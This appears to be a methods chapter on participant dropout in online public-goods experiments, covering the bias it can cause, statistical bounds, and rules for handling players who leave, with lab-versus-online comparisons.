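Departures were clustered within groups. If the 84 departures had been spread at random among the 117 groups, an average of 53 groups would have lost no one, with a standard deviation of about 3. In fact, 62 groups lost no one. That is nine more than expected and more than three standard deviations above the average, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Groups that lost anyone lost an average of 1.5 members, and 29 of the 84 departures were second or later losses from the same group.

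### The two peaks

Players were especially likely to leave around rounds 1 and 11, both of which followed a wait. Before round 1, they waited in the lobby. Before round 11, they waited for everyone in their group to read the punishment instructions and pass a new set of questions. This could take a long time, and some groups broke up entirely.

Arechar and colleagues suggest that waiting also explains the clustering. A group moves at the pace of its slowest member, and when somebody disappears, the others must wait until that person times out. While waiting, they may open another browser tab and miss their own next decision. Arechar and colleagues call this "cascading inattention." Giamattei and colleagues, two of whom worked on the MTurk experiment, also name waiting and the loss of attention that comes with it as a major source of dropout.

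This is plausible, but clustering could have other causes. A slow player who never leaves could make several partners lose patience and quit. Players might also quit one after another because cooperation in their group has collapsed. That would be much more worrying than boredom, because the groups that disappeared would be the uncooperative ones. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what sort of players left and what had happened to them before they did.

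### Estimating the chance of leaving

Arechar and colleagues analyzed dropouts with a proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The "hazard" here is the chance that a player who is still in the game leaves in the current round. It averaged about one in a hundred, with 84 departures in 8,334 player-rounds. The model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each circumstance that might matter. A factor of 2 doubles the chance of leaving, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

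The published coefficients are the natural logarithms of these factors. For example, the coefficient for the first round of either part is 2.484, and *e* to the power of 2.484 is about 12, so a player was about twelve times as likely to leave in round 1 or round 11 as expected from the trend in the other rounds.

This table converts the main coefficients in the same way. The 95 percent ranges follow from the published standard errors.

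| Circumstance | Factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First round of either part | 12.0 | 5.7 to 25 |
| Each additional round | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.01 |
| Punishment available | 1.06 | 0.33 to 3.4 |
| A partner left in the previous round | 6.7 | 3.1 to 14 |
| Higher earnings than other participants, per unit | 1.01 | 0.76 to 1.34 |
| Contributing 1 point more than partners, rounds without punishment | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
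| Contributing 1 point more than partners, rounds with punishment | 0.92 | 0.83 to 1.02 |
| Receiving 1 point more punishment than partners | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.07 |
| Giving 1 point more punishment than partners | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.07 |

Only two factors had a large effect on dropout, and both involve waiting. Players were twelve times as likely to leave at the start of a part, and nearly seven times as likely if a partner had just left. No measure of their contributions, earnings or punishments had a significant effect.

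Apart from the two peaks, the chance of leaving fell by about 9 percent with each round, although this decline is only weakly significant. Arechar and colleagues take it as a sign that players grew more loyal to the task. A simpler explanation is that players who leave lose everything they have earned so far, and that amount grows every round. The least attentive players also tend to leave early, so the average chance of leaving would fall even if no individual player became more loyal.

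Some of the estimates are fragile. In the published version, a partner's departure during the rounds without punishment makes a player about 5 times as likely to leave. In the working paper Arechar and colleagues released a few months earlier, the same coefficient implies a factor of 38. The estimate for contributions, which matters more for the question of bias, barely changed between the two versions.

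### Was dropout unrelated to the game?

Arechar and colleagues state in their conclusion that dropout was "unrelated to what happened in our experiment." Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Online Laboratory*, accept two defenses against the suspicion that dropout biased a result, which are to show that it looks random or to keep it close to zero. Because 18 percent of participants dropped out, Arechar and colleagues can use only the first defense, which relies heavily on their hazard model.

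The estimate of punishment's effect on dropout is imprecise. The coefficient is 0.056, which is close to zero, but its standard error is 0.598, so the data are compatible with punishment cutting the chance of leaving to a third or more than tripling it. If 5 percent of players would leave over ten rounds without punishment, anywhere from about 2 percent to 16 percent could leave with it. Arechar and colleagues found no evidence that punishment drove people away, but they could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

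The fixed order of the two parts makes this worse, because punishment became available after round 10 in every session. By then, players had sat through half the session, and many of the restless ones had left. The model can separate the effect of punishment from the effect of time only by assuming that the chance of leaving changes steadily from round to round, apart from the two peaks. This overlap between punishment and time probably explains much of the large standard error.

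The second peak is especially hard to interpret. Just before round 11, players had to wait, but they had also just learned that their partners would be able to take money from them, and some may have left because they disliked this. The model uses one factor for the first round of both parts, so it doesn't show whether people left in round 11 for the same reason as in round 1. The first peak is less of a concern because players who left at the start had not yet seen what their partners did.

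The evidence about individual players is better. People who had received more punishment than their partners were, if anything, slightly less likely to leave. At the top of the 95 percent range, each extra point of punishment per round raises the likelihood of leaving by only 7 percent. This is decent evidence against the most obvious worry, that players left because they were punished.

The model provides weaker evidence about sudden reactions because it uses the average punishment each player has received over all the rounds so far. A player who is first punished harshly in round 18 still has a low average, so if that player leaves in round 19 because of it, the average will barely reflect the cause. Punishment received in the previous round would have been a more sensitive measure.

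The link between contributions and dropping out is less clear when players can punish each other. A player who gave 5 points less than their partners was about 1.5 times as likely to leave, with a 95 percent range from 0.9 to 2.5. This difference isn't statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it is still worth noting because one would expect low contributors to leave when others can punish them.

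Comparing players with their own partners also misses anything that affects a whole group. If all four members stop contributing, none of them gives less than the others, even if they are all fed up. The earnings measure partly fills this gap, because it compares each player with everyone in the experiment, and members of a failing group earn less than members of a successful one. Its estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but Arechar and colleagues do not state the measure's unit, so the precision is hard to judge.

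Finally, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public-Goods Experiments* argues that the main laboratory findings would have been unlikely to reappear online if dropout had seriously distorted the data. This supports the direction of the effects, but not their size. The workers might have contributed so much more than the laboratory participants because only the friendliest groups stayed together.

Dropout may have added to the gap between online and laboratory contributions, but it probably didn't create it. In the first round, the whole groups contributed an average of 15.00 points, compared with 11.04 in the laboratory. For dropout to account for the entire difference, people in the 55 broken groups would need to have averaged about 6.6 points in that round, less than half as much as the others. A difference that large seems unlikely, because both sets of workers were recruited in the same way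 and had not yet interacted. Comparing first-round contributions in whole and broken groups would show whether dropout created the gap, but Arechar and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The same reasoning suggests that dropout does not explain the effect of punishment on contributions. Punishment raised contributions by 4.63 points per round in the groups that kept all their members. It would have to have lowered them by about 5.2 points per round in the groups that lost members for the overall effect to be zero.

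Dropout adds to the uncertainty about whether punishment raised or lowered workers' earnings. In the groups that stayed complete, earnings were only 0.60 points per round lower with punishment than without it, so a gain of 0.7 points in the groups that lost members would have been enough to turn the overall loss into a gain. If the groups that lost members were the ones where punishment became excessive, the true loss was larger than the measured one.

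"Unrelated to the experiment" is also too strong because waiting is part of the experiment, and the designer influences how long players wait. Punishment adds a second decision to each round, which gives one slow player another chance to hold up the rest. A condition with more waiting could lose more people even if nobody minds what happens in the game.

Arechar and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, writing that dropout was "most likely" due to outside causes. They also warn that their result may not carry over to other experiments, particularly if one condition drives away more people than another. They expect dropout to depend on group size, the pace of the game and how complicated the decisions are, and they recommend studying whether it also depends on players' social preferences.

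### The price of a usable group

Even with these losses, the online experiment was cheaper. Arechar and colleagues put the cost of a usable group of four at $80.08 in the laboratory and $47.32 on MTurk. The laboratory figure is four times the average pay, while the MTurk figure also includes money spent on people whose data they could not use. The costs below are divided by the 62 whole groups.

| Cost per usable MTurk group | |
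|---|---|
| Pay for its four members | $26.76 |
| Pay for people in groups that lost a member | $11.70 |
| Amazon's fees | $7.89 |
| Participation fees for workers who found no group | $0.97 |
| Total | $47.32 |

A quarter of the money spent on the MTurk sessions went to people in groups that lost at least one member. The online experiment was cheaper only because MTurk workers accepted a third of what laboratory participants received. Arechar and colleagues spent $1,441 on 18 laboratory groups, which would have paid for 30 usable groups on MTurk. At these rates of pay, the online experiment would be cheaper as long as more than about a quarter of the groups kept all their members.

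Larger groups would be more likely to lose a member. If 18 percent of players left independently of one another, only 20 percent of groups of eight would stay whole. That share would be somewhat higher if departures were clustered, because several players leaving one group spoil less data than the same number leaving different groups.

Some MTurk experiments lose far fewer workers. In the main experiment of *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), a coordination game for pairs, only 17 of 714 workers (2.4 percent) quit. The researchers credit high pay, a scoring rule that used people's dislike of losses, a consent form warning that quitters would forfeit their fee, and short waits. Workers in the public-goods game also forfeited their fee if they left, so the forfeit can't explain the difference. Shorter waits might, because a worker in a pair needs only one other person to be ready, while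 a worker in a group of four needs three.

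## How dropout can produce a false result, and what experimenters do when a player leaves

Dropout biases a comparison between two conditions when different kinds of people leave each one. Such dropout can make punishment appear to raise contributions even if punishment changes nobody's behavior. Arechar and colleagues found no sign that punishment drove workers away on MTurk, but they could have missed a sizable effect.

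### Departures that look like cooperation

Suppose 200 people play a public-goods game, 100 with punishment and 100 without. In each condition, half the players always contribute all 20 of their points and the other half always contribute nothing. Punishment doesn't change what anyone contributes, but half of the free riders in the punishment condition quit because they dislike losing points.

Without punishment, the average contribution is 10 points. With punishment, 50 contributors and 25 free riders remain, and they contribute 1,000 points in total, an average of 13.3. An experimenter who analyzed only the people who stayed would report that punishment raised contributions by a third, and the difference would be statistically significant. A larger sample would make the experimenter more confident in the wrong answer. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the two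 conditions alike at the start and players leave afterwards.

Excluding every group that lost a member would not remove the bias. If the computer formed groups of four at random and players left independently of one another, only 32 percent of the groups with punishment would keep all four members. Those members would also contribute 13.3 points on average, because they all chose to stay.

Dropout can also produce a false effect when equal numbers leave each condition. If 25 contributors quit the condition without punishment because they are tired of supporting free riders, a quarter of the players have now left each condition. But the average contribution among those who stayed without punishment is 6.7 points, so the false effect has doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 points. Experimenters therefore need to know who left as well as how many. In a public-goods game, they can compare the first-round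 contributions of players who later left with those of players who stayed.

### How wrong could the result be?

Nobody can observe what the missing players would have contributed, but it must have been between 0 and 20 points. This is enough to calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest averages that the full sample could have had:

average for everyone = share who stayed × their average + share who left × the leavers' average

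In the punishment condition, three quarters of the players stayed and contributed 13.3 points on average. If the players who left would have contributed nothing, the average for everyone would be 10. If they would each have contributed 20, it would be 15. Nobody left the other condition in the original example, and the average there was 10, so the effect of punishment is between 0 and 5 points. The true effect, zero, is at the bottom of that range, so a careful experimenter would not conclude that punishment worked.

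These bounds require no assumption about why people left, but they are often too wide to be useful. The whole groups on MTurk contributed 4.63 points more with punishment than without it, but they contained only 53 percent of the people who started. If we treat everyone else as missing, the average effect could be anywhere from −6.9 to +11.8 points. The ends of that range are implausible, because they require every missing person to have changed their contribution by the full 20 points in the same direction. But any narrower range requires an assumption about the missing people.

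Trimming bounds, often called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, rely on one such assumption, that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. For example, punishment might drive some people away but never persuade anyone to stay. Everyone who stayed with punishment would then have stayed without it too. The players who stayed in the condition without punishment would include the same kinds of people, plus some who would have quit if they had faced punishment. The experimenter doesn't know which players these are, but can estimate how many there are from the dropout rates.

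In the example, the experimenter first removes the 25 highest contributors from the condition without punishment, which lowers its average to 6.7, and then removes the 25 lowest instead, which raises it to 13.3. The average with punishment was 13.3, so the effect is between 0 and 6.7 points. This estimate applies only to people who would have stayed in either condition.

This range is wider than the worst-case range because many players left one condition and none left the other. Trimming is much more useful when both conditions lose players at similar rates. If 20 percent of players left without punishment and 25 percent left with it, the worst-case range for the effect would be 9 points wide. Trimming would remove only one in sixteen of the remaining players from the condition without punishment. If half of the remaining players in that condition had contributed everything and half nothing,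 the range from trimming would be 1.3 points wide.

The assumption is hard to defend in a punishment experiment, because punishment may drive free riders away and also persuade contributors to stay, as in the example where a quarter of the players left each condition. Since the dropout rates were equal, the method would trim nothing and would give the false effect of 6.7 points as if it were exact.

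### Eyeliner and weight loss

Selective dropout has produced false results in web studies. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) used standard social psychology tasks and found that 30 to 50 percent of participants quit before the end. They then showed that such losses can distort a comparison.

In one experiment, people had to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave and write about it. Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave one. Many participants had quit after seeing what they had to write about, which left a group that was 43 percent women for eyeliner and 30 percent for aftershave.

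The share of women can't explain all 23 pounds, though. If the men outweighed the women by 30 pounds, which is roughly the American average, 13 percentage points more women would lower the average weight by only 4 pounds. The rest must have come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed. A researcher who corrected for sex would still have wrongly concluded that eyeliner makes people much lighter.

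Zhou and Fishbach also obtained the result that recalling a few happy events takes more effort than recalling many. A likely explanation is that people who struggled to think of many events gave up, leaving only those who found it easy.

Another of their false results is more worrying because it is believable. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked everyone again. Explaining their position seemed to increase people's support for gun control. But 36 percent of those who had to explain dropped out, compared with none of the others, and Collins reports that most of the dropouts opposed gun control.

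Everyone had stated a position at the beginning, which left a record of what the dropouts believed. An experimenter could get similar information in a public-goods game by having all groups play a few rounds without punishment and then introducing it in half of them.

Zhou and Fishbach urge researchers to minimize dropout and to report it. In their last experiment, they cut it in half by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and having them write out the sentence "I will answer open-ended questions." This may work partly because people who hate writing leave before the experimenter assigns them to a condition, when their departure can't bias the comparison. Zhou and Fishbach call it a partial remedy. Halving a dropout rate of 36 percent, for example, would still leave 18 percent.

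Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, describes a replication that ran into the same problem. Its participants wrote about either scarcity or a neutral topic. The effect was significant but smaller than in the original study (0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.42). However, the scarcity task caused many more people to drop out than the neutral one did. Without that difference, the bloggers might have counted the result as a partial success.

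Even very low dropout can be uneven across conditions, but it can't distort the result much. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, only 2.8 percent of participants dropped out. Excluding people whose first message from the AI failed to arrive, the rate was 3.7 percent in one condition and less than 1 percent in the other two, a significant difference. In a game with contributions from 0 to 20, losing 3.7 percent of one condition and 1 percent of another would change the difference in average contributions by less than one point, even in the worst case.

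The people in these experiments worked alone, so when someone quit, only that person's answers were lost. In a live group game, a departure also affects the players who stay, and the experimenter has to decide how they will continue.

### Ending the game or playing on

The simplest rule is to end the game for the whole group when one player leaves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players competed live, and if one player took too long over a decision, the game ended for both. This happened to only five pairs, so almost any rule would have worked. Only one of the five had played long enough to contribute data to the main analysis, and removing it left 171 pairs and essentially the same results.

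Ending the game when a player leaves is more wasteful in larger groups, because one departure stops the game for several others. It also removes that group's later rounds from the data. If uncooperative groups tend to lose members sooner, cooperative groups will supply a growing share of the data as the rounds go on. Average contributions could then appear steady even though they were falling in every group.

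Arechar and colleagues instead let the remaining players continue as a smaller group. They kept the multiplier at 1.6, so when one of four players left, the return on each point rose from 0.4 to 0.53.

The experimenter could keep the return at 0.4 by lowering the multiplier to 1.2, but each contribution would then earn the group less. The table compares the two options, with 20 points per player per round.

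| | Four players | Three players, multiplier stays at 1.6 | Three players, return stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| What a player loses by contributing a point | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| What the others gain from that point in total | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Each player's earnings if everyone contributes everything | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Earnings of a lone free rider | 44 | 41.3 | 36 |

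If the multiplier stays fixed after a player leaves, contributing costs each remaining player less, so the departure might raise contributions. If each player's return per contributed point stays fixed instead, the cost of contributing doesn't change, but full cooperation adds only 4 points to each player's earnings instead of 12. In both cases, two players can punish a free rider instead of three.

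Dropout can therefore also produce a false result when the players who remain are a fair sample. Suppose punishment adds waiting time and so makes more people leave, but free riders and contributors are equally likely to go. More of the groups with punishment then shrink, and with a fixed multiplier, members of a smaller group have a stronger incentive to contribute. Contributions could rise for that reason alone.

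In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) also kept the multiplier fixed when a player left. They ran 360 versions of the game, with groups of 2 to 20 players. The problem is much smaller in large groups, because one departure raises the return by a third in a group of four but by only 5 percent in a group of 20.

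The experimenters classified each game by the return they had assigned to it, even if departures later changed that return. Medical researchers call this "intent to treat." The experimenters also adjusted their measure of success, normalized efficiency, which places a group's earnings on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything). In each round, they calculated both ends of the scale for the players still present, so a group did not appear less cooperative just because it had shrunk.

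Letting the remaining players continue after someone leaves can save a lot of data. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, an MTurk experiment on how people learn from one another, 269 people started and 225 finished. The researchers wanted groups of ten but accepted groups as small as five. Only 16 of the 30 groups had ten members throughout, so excluding incomplete groups would have discarded nearly half the groups.

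### Letting the computer play

A third option is to have the computer decide for the missing player, which keeps the group at full size. Suri and Watts (2010) did this on MTurk in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*. Their ten-round games needed 24 people at once, each linked to five others, so a single departure could have spoiled the game for everyone.

If a player missed a round, the computer repeated that player's last contribution. If the player had never contributed, it chose 0 or 10 at random, since about 70 percent of first-round contributions were one or the other. Suri and Watts kept only games in which people had made at least 90 percent of the contributions. A full game had 240 contributions, so up to 24 could be automatic.

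Repeating the last contribution keeps one player's contribution fixed while everyone else's may be declining. Suppose four people with 20 points per round follow the rule that Fischbacher and Gächter fitted to their contribution tables, under which contributions level off at about 1.7 points. If one of the four leaves after giving 8 points and the computer keeps giving 8, the other three level off at 2.9 points. If the computer's 8 points are also included in the group average, that average is 4.2 points, two and a half times what it would have been if nobody had left.

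Suri and Watts's experiments show that people respond to computer players. In some games, they deliberately gave four of the 24 positions to computer players that contributed either everything or nothing in every round. People contributed more when the computer players gave everything and less when they gave nothing. Automatic decisions for missing players would presumably influence those players' partners in the same way.

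The computer could use a more flexible rule, basing a missing player's decisions on what other participants did earlier. Schubert (2025) quotes this suggestion from the developers of LIONESS Lab, the current version of the software behind the MTurk experiment, in the user forum post *Looking for example experiments with programmed "robot" participants*. A computer player that followed its partners would let contributions decline more naturally. But it would also be a conditional cooperator by design, so the experimenter would be adding the behavior that the game is supposed to measure.

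Automatic decisions also raise the problem of deception. Suri and Watts set up some positions for a computer to play, and did not explicitly tell people that this might happen. They acknowledge that experimental economists reject deception on principle, while psychologists accept it if the benefit to research outweighs the harm. They thought the harm here was minimal. They say they could have warned players that automated agents might sometimes take part, but doubt that this would have changed the results.

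Arechar and colleagues point out that the damage can extend to groups that nobody leaves. Once people suspect that a partner might be a computer, they can't be sure that any contribution they see is real. Warning them about this avoids deception, but they will still have doubts, and the warning may even increase them. This is a particular problem for research on cooperation, because someone who gladly rewards a generous stranger may see no reason to be generous to a program.

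Arechar and colleagues also mention Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, as research that used automatic decisions. Groups of 24 MTurk workers played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects, and they could also choose their partners. Replacing a missing player is harder in such a game because the automatic decisions must also cover which partnership proposals to accept. A computer player that always cooperated could become a popular partner and change who was linked to whom.

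Suri and Watts found it hard to fill groups of 24 at short notice, so they built a standing panel of 152 experienced workers and told them the evening before when the next games would take place. A panel shortens the wait for partners, but the same people play repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ran 94 games with only 108 different people, who must have played about 21 games each on average.

### Replacing the player, or counting absence as a choice

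Experimenters can also replace a player who leaves. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind platform for live experiments with people and AI agents. The experimenter's screen shows who has disconnected or is lagging behind. The experimenter can send that person an attention check and, if they don't respond, remove and replace them mid-session. In a year of public use, 88 experimenters ran studies on the platform with 9,195 participants.

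Replacing a player who leaves keeps the group at full size without deceiving anyone, but the newcomer has no history with the others. Someone who joins in round 8 has not seen contributions fall and has never been punished for free riding. Newcomers may well contribute generously at first, as most people do in a first round, and so partly restart the game. Replacement is therefore better suited to discussions and one-off decisions than to measuring how contributions decline over time.

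Janssen, Lee and Sundaram (2016), in *Stimulating Contributions to Public Goods through Information Feedback*, avoided the problem by making absence one of the choices in the game. They had 900 students at Arizona State University play over five days, in groups of 5 or 20. Students contributed time rather than points, by logging in to a website at certain hours and clicking on activities, which earned money for the whole group. Someone who stayed away earned the group nothing but still received a share of what the others earned.

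Everyone therefore stayed in the data. But the experimenters couldn't tell a student who deliberately left the work to others from one who was ill or forgot, although only the first was free riding in the usual sense. The design suits questions about how much people participate, but it can't show how conditional cooperators would respond if they were paying attention.

### Lost connections and long waits

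All of these rules depend on the software detecting that a player has left. *Unstable connection and desychronisation* (Schubert, 2026) describes a test of a 40-round game for groups of eight in LIONESS Lab, in which one player lost the wireless connection for about 20 seconds and came back on the wrong page. The program did not count the player as a dropout, so the other seven waited indefinitely for someone who could not continue.

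A member of the LIONESS team replied that the software removes a player who has been disconnected for more than 30 seconds, and the rest of the group then continues. With a longer interruption, the group would therefore have lost only one player, but the short one stopped the whole game. A shorter limit would prevent some of these stoppages, but it would also remove more people with poor connections, who may differ from other participants in income or location.

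oTree's *Wait pages*, part of the manual for another widely used program, describes players getting stuck while waiting as a common problem, especially online. It includes code that lets someone who has waited more than five minutes for a group continue alone. That spares the participant a wasted session, but a person playing alone provides no data on cooperation. For players who disappear later, a user in the oTree forum thread *experiments online in groups* (2022) recommends a time limit on every page, and adds that a bot can take over from anyone who drops out.

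Alsobay and colleagues used Empirica, open-source software built for live games with many players. Qian and colleagues argue that Empirica and oTree require substantial programming skill and that their own platform does not. Even on an easier platform, the experimenter has to choose what happens when a player leaves, preferably before collecting any data. The same program can often end the game, shrink the group or fill in the missing player's decisions.

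### Paying people to stay

Experimenters can reduce departures by making people who leave forfeit money. Benbunan-Fich (2023), in *To Pay or Not to Pay*, defends this on ethical grounds, arguing that paying online participants who drop out puts the benefits of the many who finish at risk and makes the research less valuable. An obvious objection is that people should be free to withdraw from research, and that a penalty also falls on those who lose their connection.

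Alsobay and colleagues took a middle course. They paid everyone $1 for showing up, and players earned another 10 cents per round and $1 for every 300 coins. Anyone the software found idle or offline, even while waiting for the game to start, kept only the $1. The researchers explained this rule in the recruitment notice and required players to confirm that they understood it before joining a game.

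A forfeit can reduce dropout and still leave it selective, because players have different amounts to lose. In the four-player game from Zurich, at the same rate of $1 per 300 coins, a lone free rider who earns 44 coins per round has built up $1.47 after ten rounds. If the others take away 12 coins in each round, the total is only $1.07. Punishment therefore gives the free rider a new reason to leave and less money to forfeit by leaving. A fixed bonus for finishing would give everyone the same reason to stay. The payment of 10 cents per round partly does this, since it does not depend on how anyone plays.

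### The rules for 360 versions of the game

Alsobay and colleagues had to keep up to 20 people together for up to 30 rounds. They recruited most of them on Prolific and warned them that a game could last from 5 to 50 minutes. Participants learned the rules in an interactive walkthrough of their own version of the game, then waited in a lobby for the others.

Alsobay and colleagues added a ready check about halfway through their first wave of games and used it throughout the second. Once enough people had arrived, each had 20 seconds to click a button to confirm that they were ready. The software removed anyone who did not, so that people who had wandered off while waiting would not disrupt the first round.

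A player who did nothing for 50 seconds saw a prompt to confirm they were still there, and had another 30 seconds to respond before being removed. The software also removed anyone who was offline for more than three stages. Each round had three stages of up to 45 seconds, so the game could continue briefly with an absent player still in it. In some versions, players' points started in the common pot and they had to withdraw what they wanted to keep. If points stay where they started when time runs out, an absent player would contribute everything in those versions but would count as a free rider in the standard ones.

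Alsobay and colleagues discarded any game in which the number of players who completed the first round was more than 18 percent below the intended group size. Groups of up to five therefore had to be complete, while a group of 20 could be missing up to three people. This rule removed 31 of 366 games in the first wave and 53 of 470 in the second, about 10 percent overall.

They then tested whether the features of a game, including punishment, predicted whether they had to discard it. Punishment had no significant effect (p = 0.446), but this estimate, like the dropout estimates from MTurk, is quite uncertain. If they discarded 10 percent of games without punishment, the standard error implies that the figure for games with punishment could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 percent.

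The test is useful because people read about punishment in the walkthrough, before the game began. If many had left because they disliked the idea of losing money to strangers, more of the games with punishment would have started short of players. But the test covers only the period up to the end of the first round, so it doesn't detect players who quit later, such as someone who leaves in round 12 after losing points to others.

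Another check partly covers later departures. Alsobay and colleagues' plan could also mean discarding games that lost more than 18 percent of their players at any time. When they applied this stricter rule, 318 games remained in the first wave instead of 335, and 382 in the second instead of 417. Average contributions and earnings hardly changed.

The stricter rule removed only 52 of 752 games, which suggests that the ready check, the forfeits and the choice of participants kept dropout fairly low. Large losses in a few games therefore did not produce the results, but smaller losses spread over many games could still have biased them. For example, a group of 20 could lose three free riders and stay in the analysis under either rule. Alsobay and colleagues ran matching games with and without punishment and made their data public, so anyone can compare how many players left each kind of game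 after the first round and what those players had been contributing.

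## Students assigned at random to the laboratory or the internet

Arechar and colleagues could not separate the effect of the setting from the effects of the sample and the stakes. Ozono and Nakama (2022), in *Effects of experimental situation on group cooperation and individual performance*, isolated the effect of the setting by randomly assigning students at Kagoshima University in Japan to the laboratory or the internet. They found no significant difference in contributions or punishment, but with only 33 groups they could easily have missed a large difference.

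### One sample in two settings

In November 2020, Ozono and Nakama emailed students who had signed up for psychology experiments and accepted only those who could attend either a laboratory or an online session, whichever they were assigned. They randomly assigned 55 to the laboratory and 59 to online sessions. Seven cancelled, four from the laboratory and three from the online sessions, which is too few to make the two groups much less comparable.

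The students played in fixed groups of three, for ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it. Each student received 20 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied the group's contributions by 1.5, so each contributed point returned 0.5 to every member. Each deduction point cost the punisher 1 point and took 2 from the target.

The laboratory and online groups differed in little besides location. The laboratory students sat in partitioned booths, with the experimenter at the front of the room, and could hear one another typing. The online students joined a Zoom meeting from their own computers. Students in both groups used the same software, heard the same announcement and had to type their questions to the experimenter in Zoom. They all earned 1 yen per point, paid in Amazon gift cards.

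Two ideas predict lower contributions online. According to social distance theory, people are less generous to partners who feel remote from them. People may also behave better when an experimenter is in the room. Ozono and Nakama also thought that students at home might punish more freely, because taking money from someone is less awkward when that person isn't sitting nearby.

The students' online sessions were much more orderly than those on MTurk. Students joined a meeting at a fixed time, run by a professor at their own university, and had little reason to doubt that their partners were real. None ran out of time on a decision, whereas 18 percent of the MTurk workers dropped out. The experiment therefore tests how students play at home under supervision and can't show how they would play unsupervised.

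### Why 33 groups cannot show that the settings are alike

Eight students were left over when the computer formed groups of three, so they played with a program instead. Without these students, Ozono and Nakama had 16 groups in the laboratory and 17 online. Members of a group react to one another, so the 99 students in these groups provide only 33 independent observations.

The table gives the differences between the two settings in standard deviations, which measure how much groups in the same setting vary. The 95 percent ranges are approximate and are based on the number of groups. A negative number means the true difference is in the opposite direction to the observed one.

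| | p-value | Observed difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions without punishment | 0.552 | 0.26 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| Contributions with punishment | 0.815 | 0.05 | −0.6 to 0.7 |
| Points spent on punishment | 0.387 | 0.38 | −0.3 to 1.1 |

These ranges are so wide that Kagoshima's students might differ by 0.9 standard deviations between the two settings, or not at all. If the average contributions of groups in the same setting had a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would be 4.5 points per player per round. That is more than the 4.2-point difference between MTurk workers and laboratory participants when nobody could punish.

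Ozono and Nakama, however, conclude that the differences between the settings "do not require serious consideration." They calculated the experiment's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. If the true difference in contributions without punishment were 0.26 standard deviations, as observed, an experiment of this size would detect it only 11 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require 472 groups, or 1,416 students.

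This doesn't follow. The figure of 472 depends on the size of the observed difference, not on the number of groups that played. Six groups that happened to show a difference of 0.26 would also have led to 472, and nobody would accept six groups as evidence that the settings are alike. The calculation also treats the observed difference as the true one, although it is only a rough estimate. If the true difference is 0.9, about 40 groups would be enough to detect it.

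Power calculated afterwards from the observed difference also adds no information beyond the p-value. By this method, a result that only just reaches significance has a power of about 50 percent, and every non-significant result has less. Such low power is no reason to believe that there is no difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

Ozono and Nakama's argument is close to a sound one. Researchers might reasonably ignore a difference as small as 0.26 standard deviations, but they would have to show that the true difference is that small. They could do so with an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance on the largest difference they would ignore and claim equivalence only if the whole plausible range, usually the 90 percent range, lies within that limit.

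If the limit were half a standard deviation, Ozono and Nakama's study would have been too small to pass this test. With 16 groups in one setting and 17 in the other, the 90 percent range extends almost 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it would cross the limit even if the two averages were identical. A study would need about 140 groups in total, or 420 students, to have an 80 percent chance of passing if the setting truly made no difference.

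### A more precise answer from Paris

An earlier experiment in Paris gives a better estimate for contributions, though it did not include punishment. Hergueux and Jacquemet (2012), in *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, had 180 people play in a university laboratory and 202 play online. The revised version appeared as a chapter of a doctoral thesis (Hergueux, 2014) and in a journal in 2015.

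People signed up for a time slot without knowing where they would play, and the experimenters then assigned them to a setting in order of registration. This wasn't strictly random, but it kept people from choosing their setting. Some selection could still occur afterwards, because a person who wouldn't travel to the laboratory might log in from home. The experimenters also turned away anyone who arrived at the laboratory after its 20 seats had filled, but accepted everyone online. Leaving out the online participants who logged in after the first 20 did not change the results.

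Each person received €10 and played a public-goods game once, in a group of four with a return of 0.4. They contributed an average of €3.64 in the laboratory and €3.89 online, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Nobody learned what the others had done until the end of the experiment, so all 382 people count as separate observations.

The standard deviations that Hergueux reports imply a 95 percent range for the true difference of €0.33 less online to €0.83 more. Anyone willing to ignore differences of less than €1 could therefore treat the two settings as equivalent. This result is much stronger than the one from Kagoshima, although neither experiment found a significant difference.

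The Paris experiment also helps to interpret the MTurk experiment. On a 20-point scale, the range for the effect of playing online in Paris is from 0.7 points less to 1.7 points more, while MTurk workers contributed 4.0 points more than laboratory participants in the first round. If Americans respond to the setting as the Parisians did, playing online would explain less than half of that gap, and the rest would have to come from differences in the sample or the stakes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Parisians played a single round and the Americans knew they would meet the same partners again.

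The same students also played other games, in which the online group behaved quite differently from the laboratory group. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of €10 to give to a partner who has no say. Participants gave €1.62 in the laboratory and €3.36 online. In the trust game, one person sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Online participants sent more and returned much more. These results are the opposite of what social distance theory predicts, which is that people will give less to others online.

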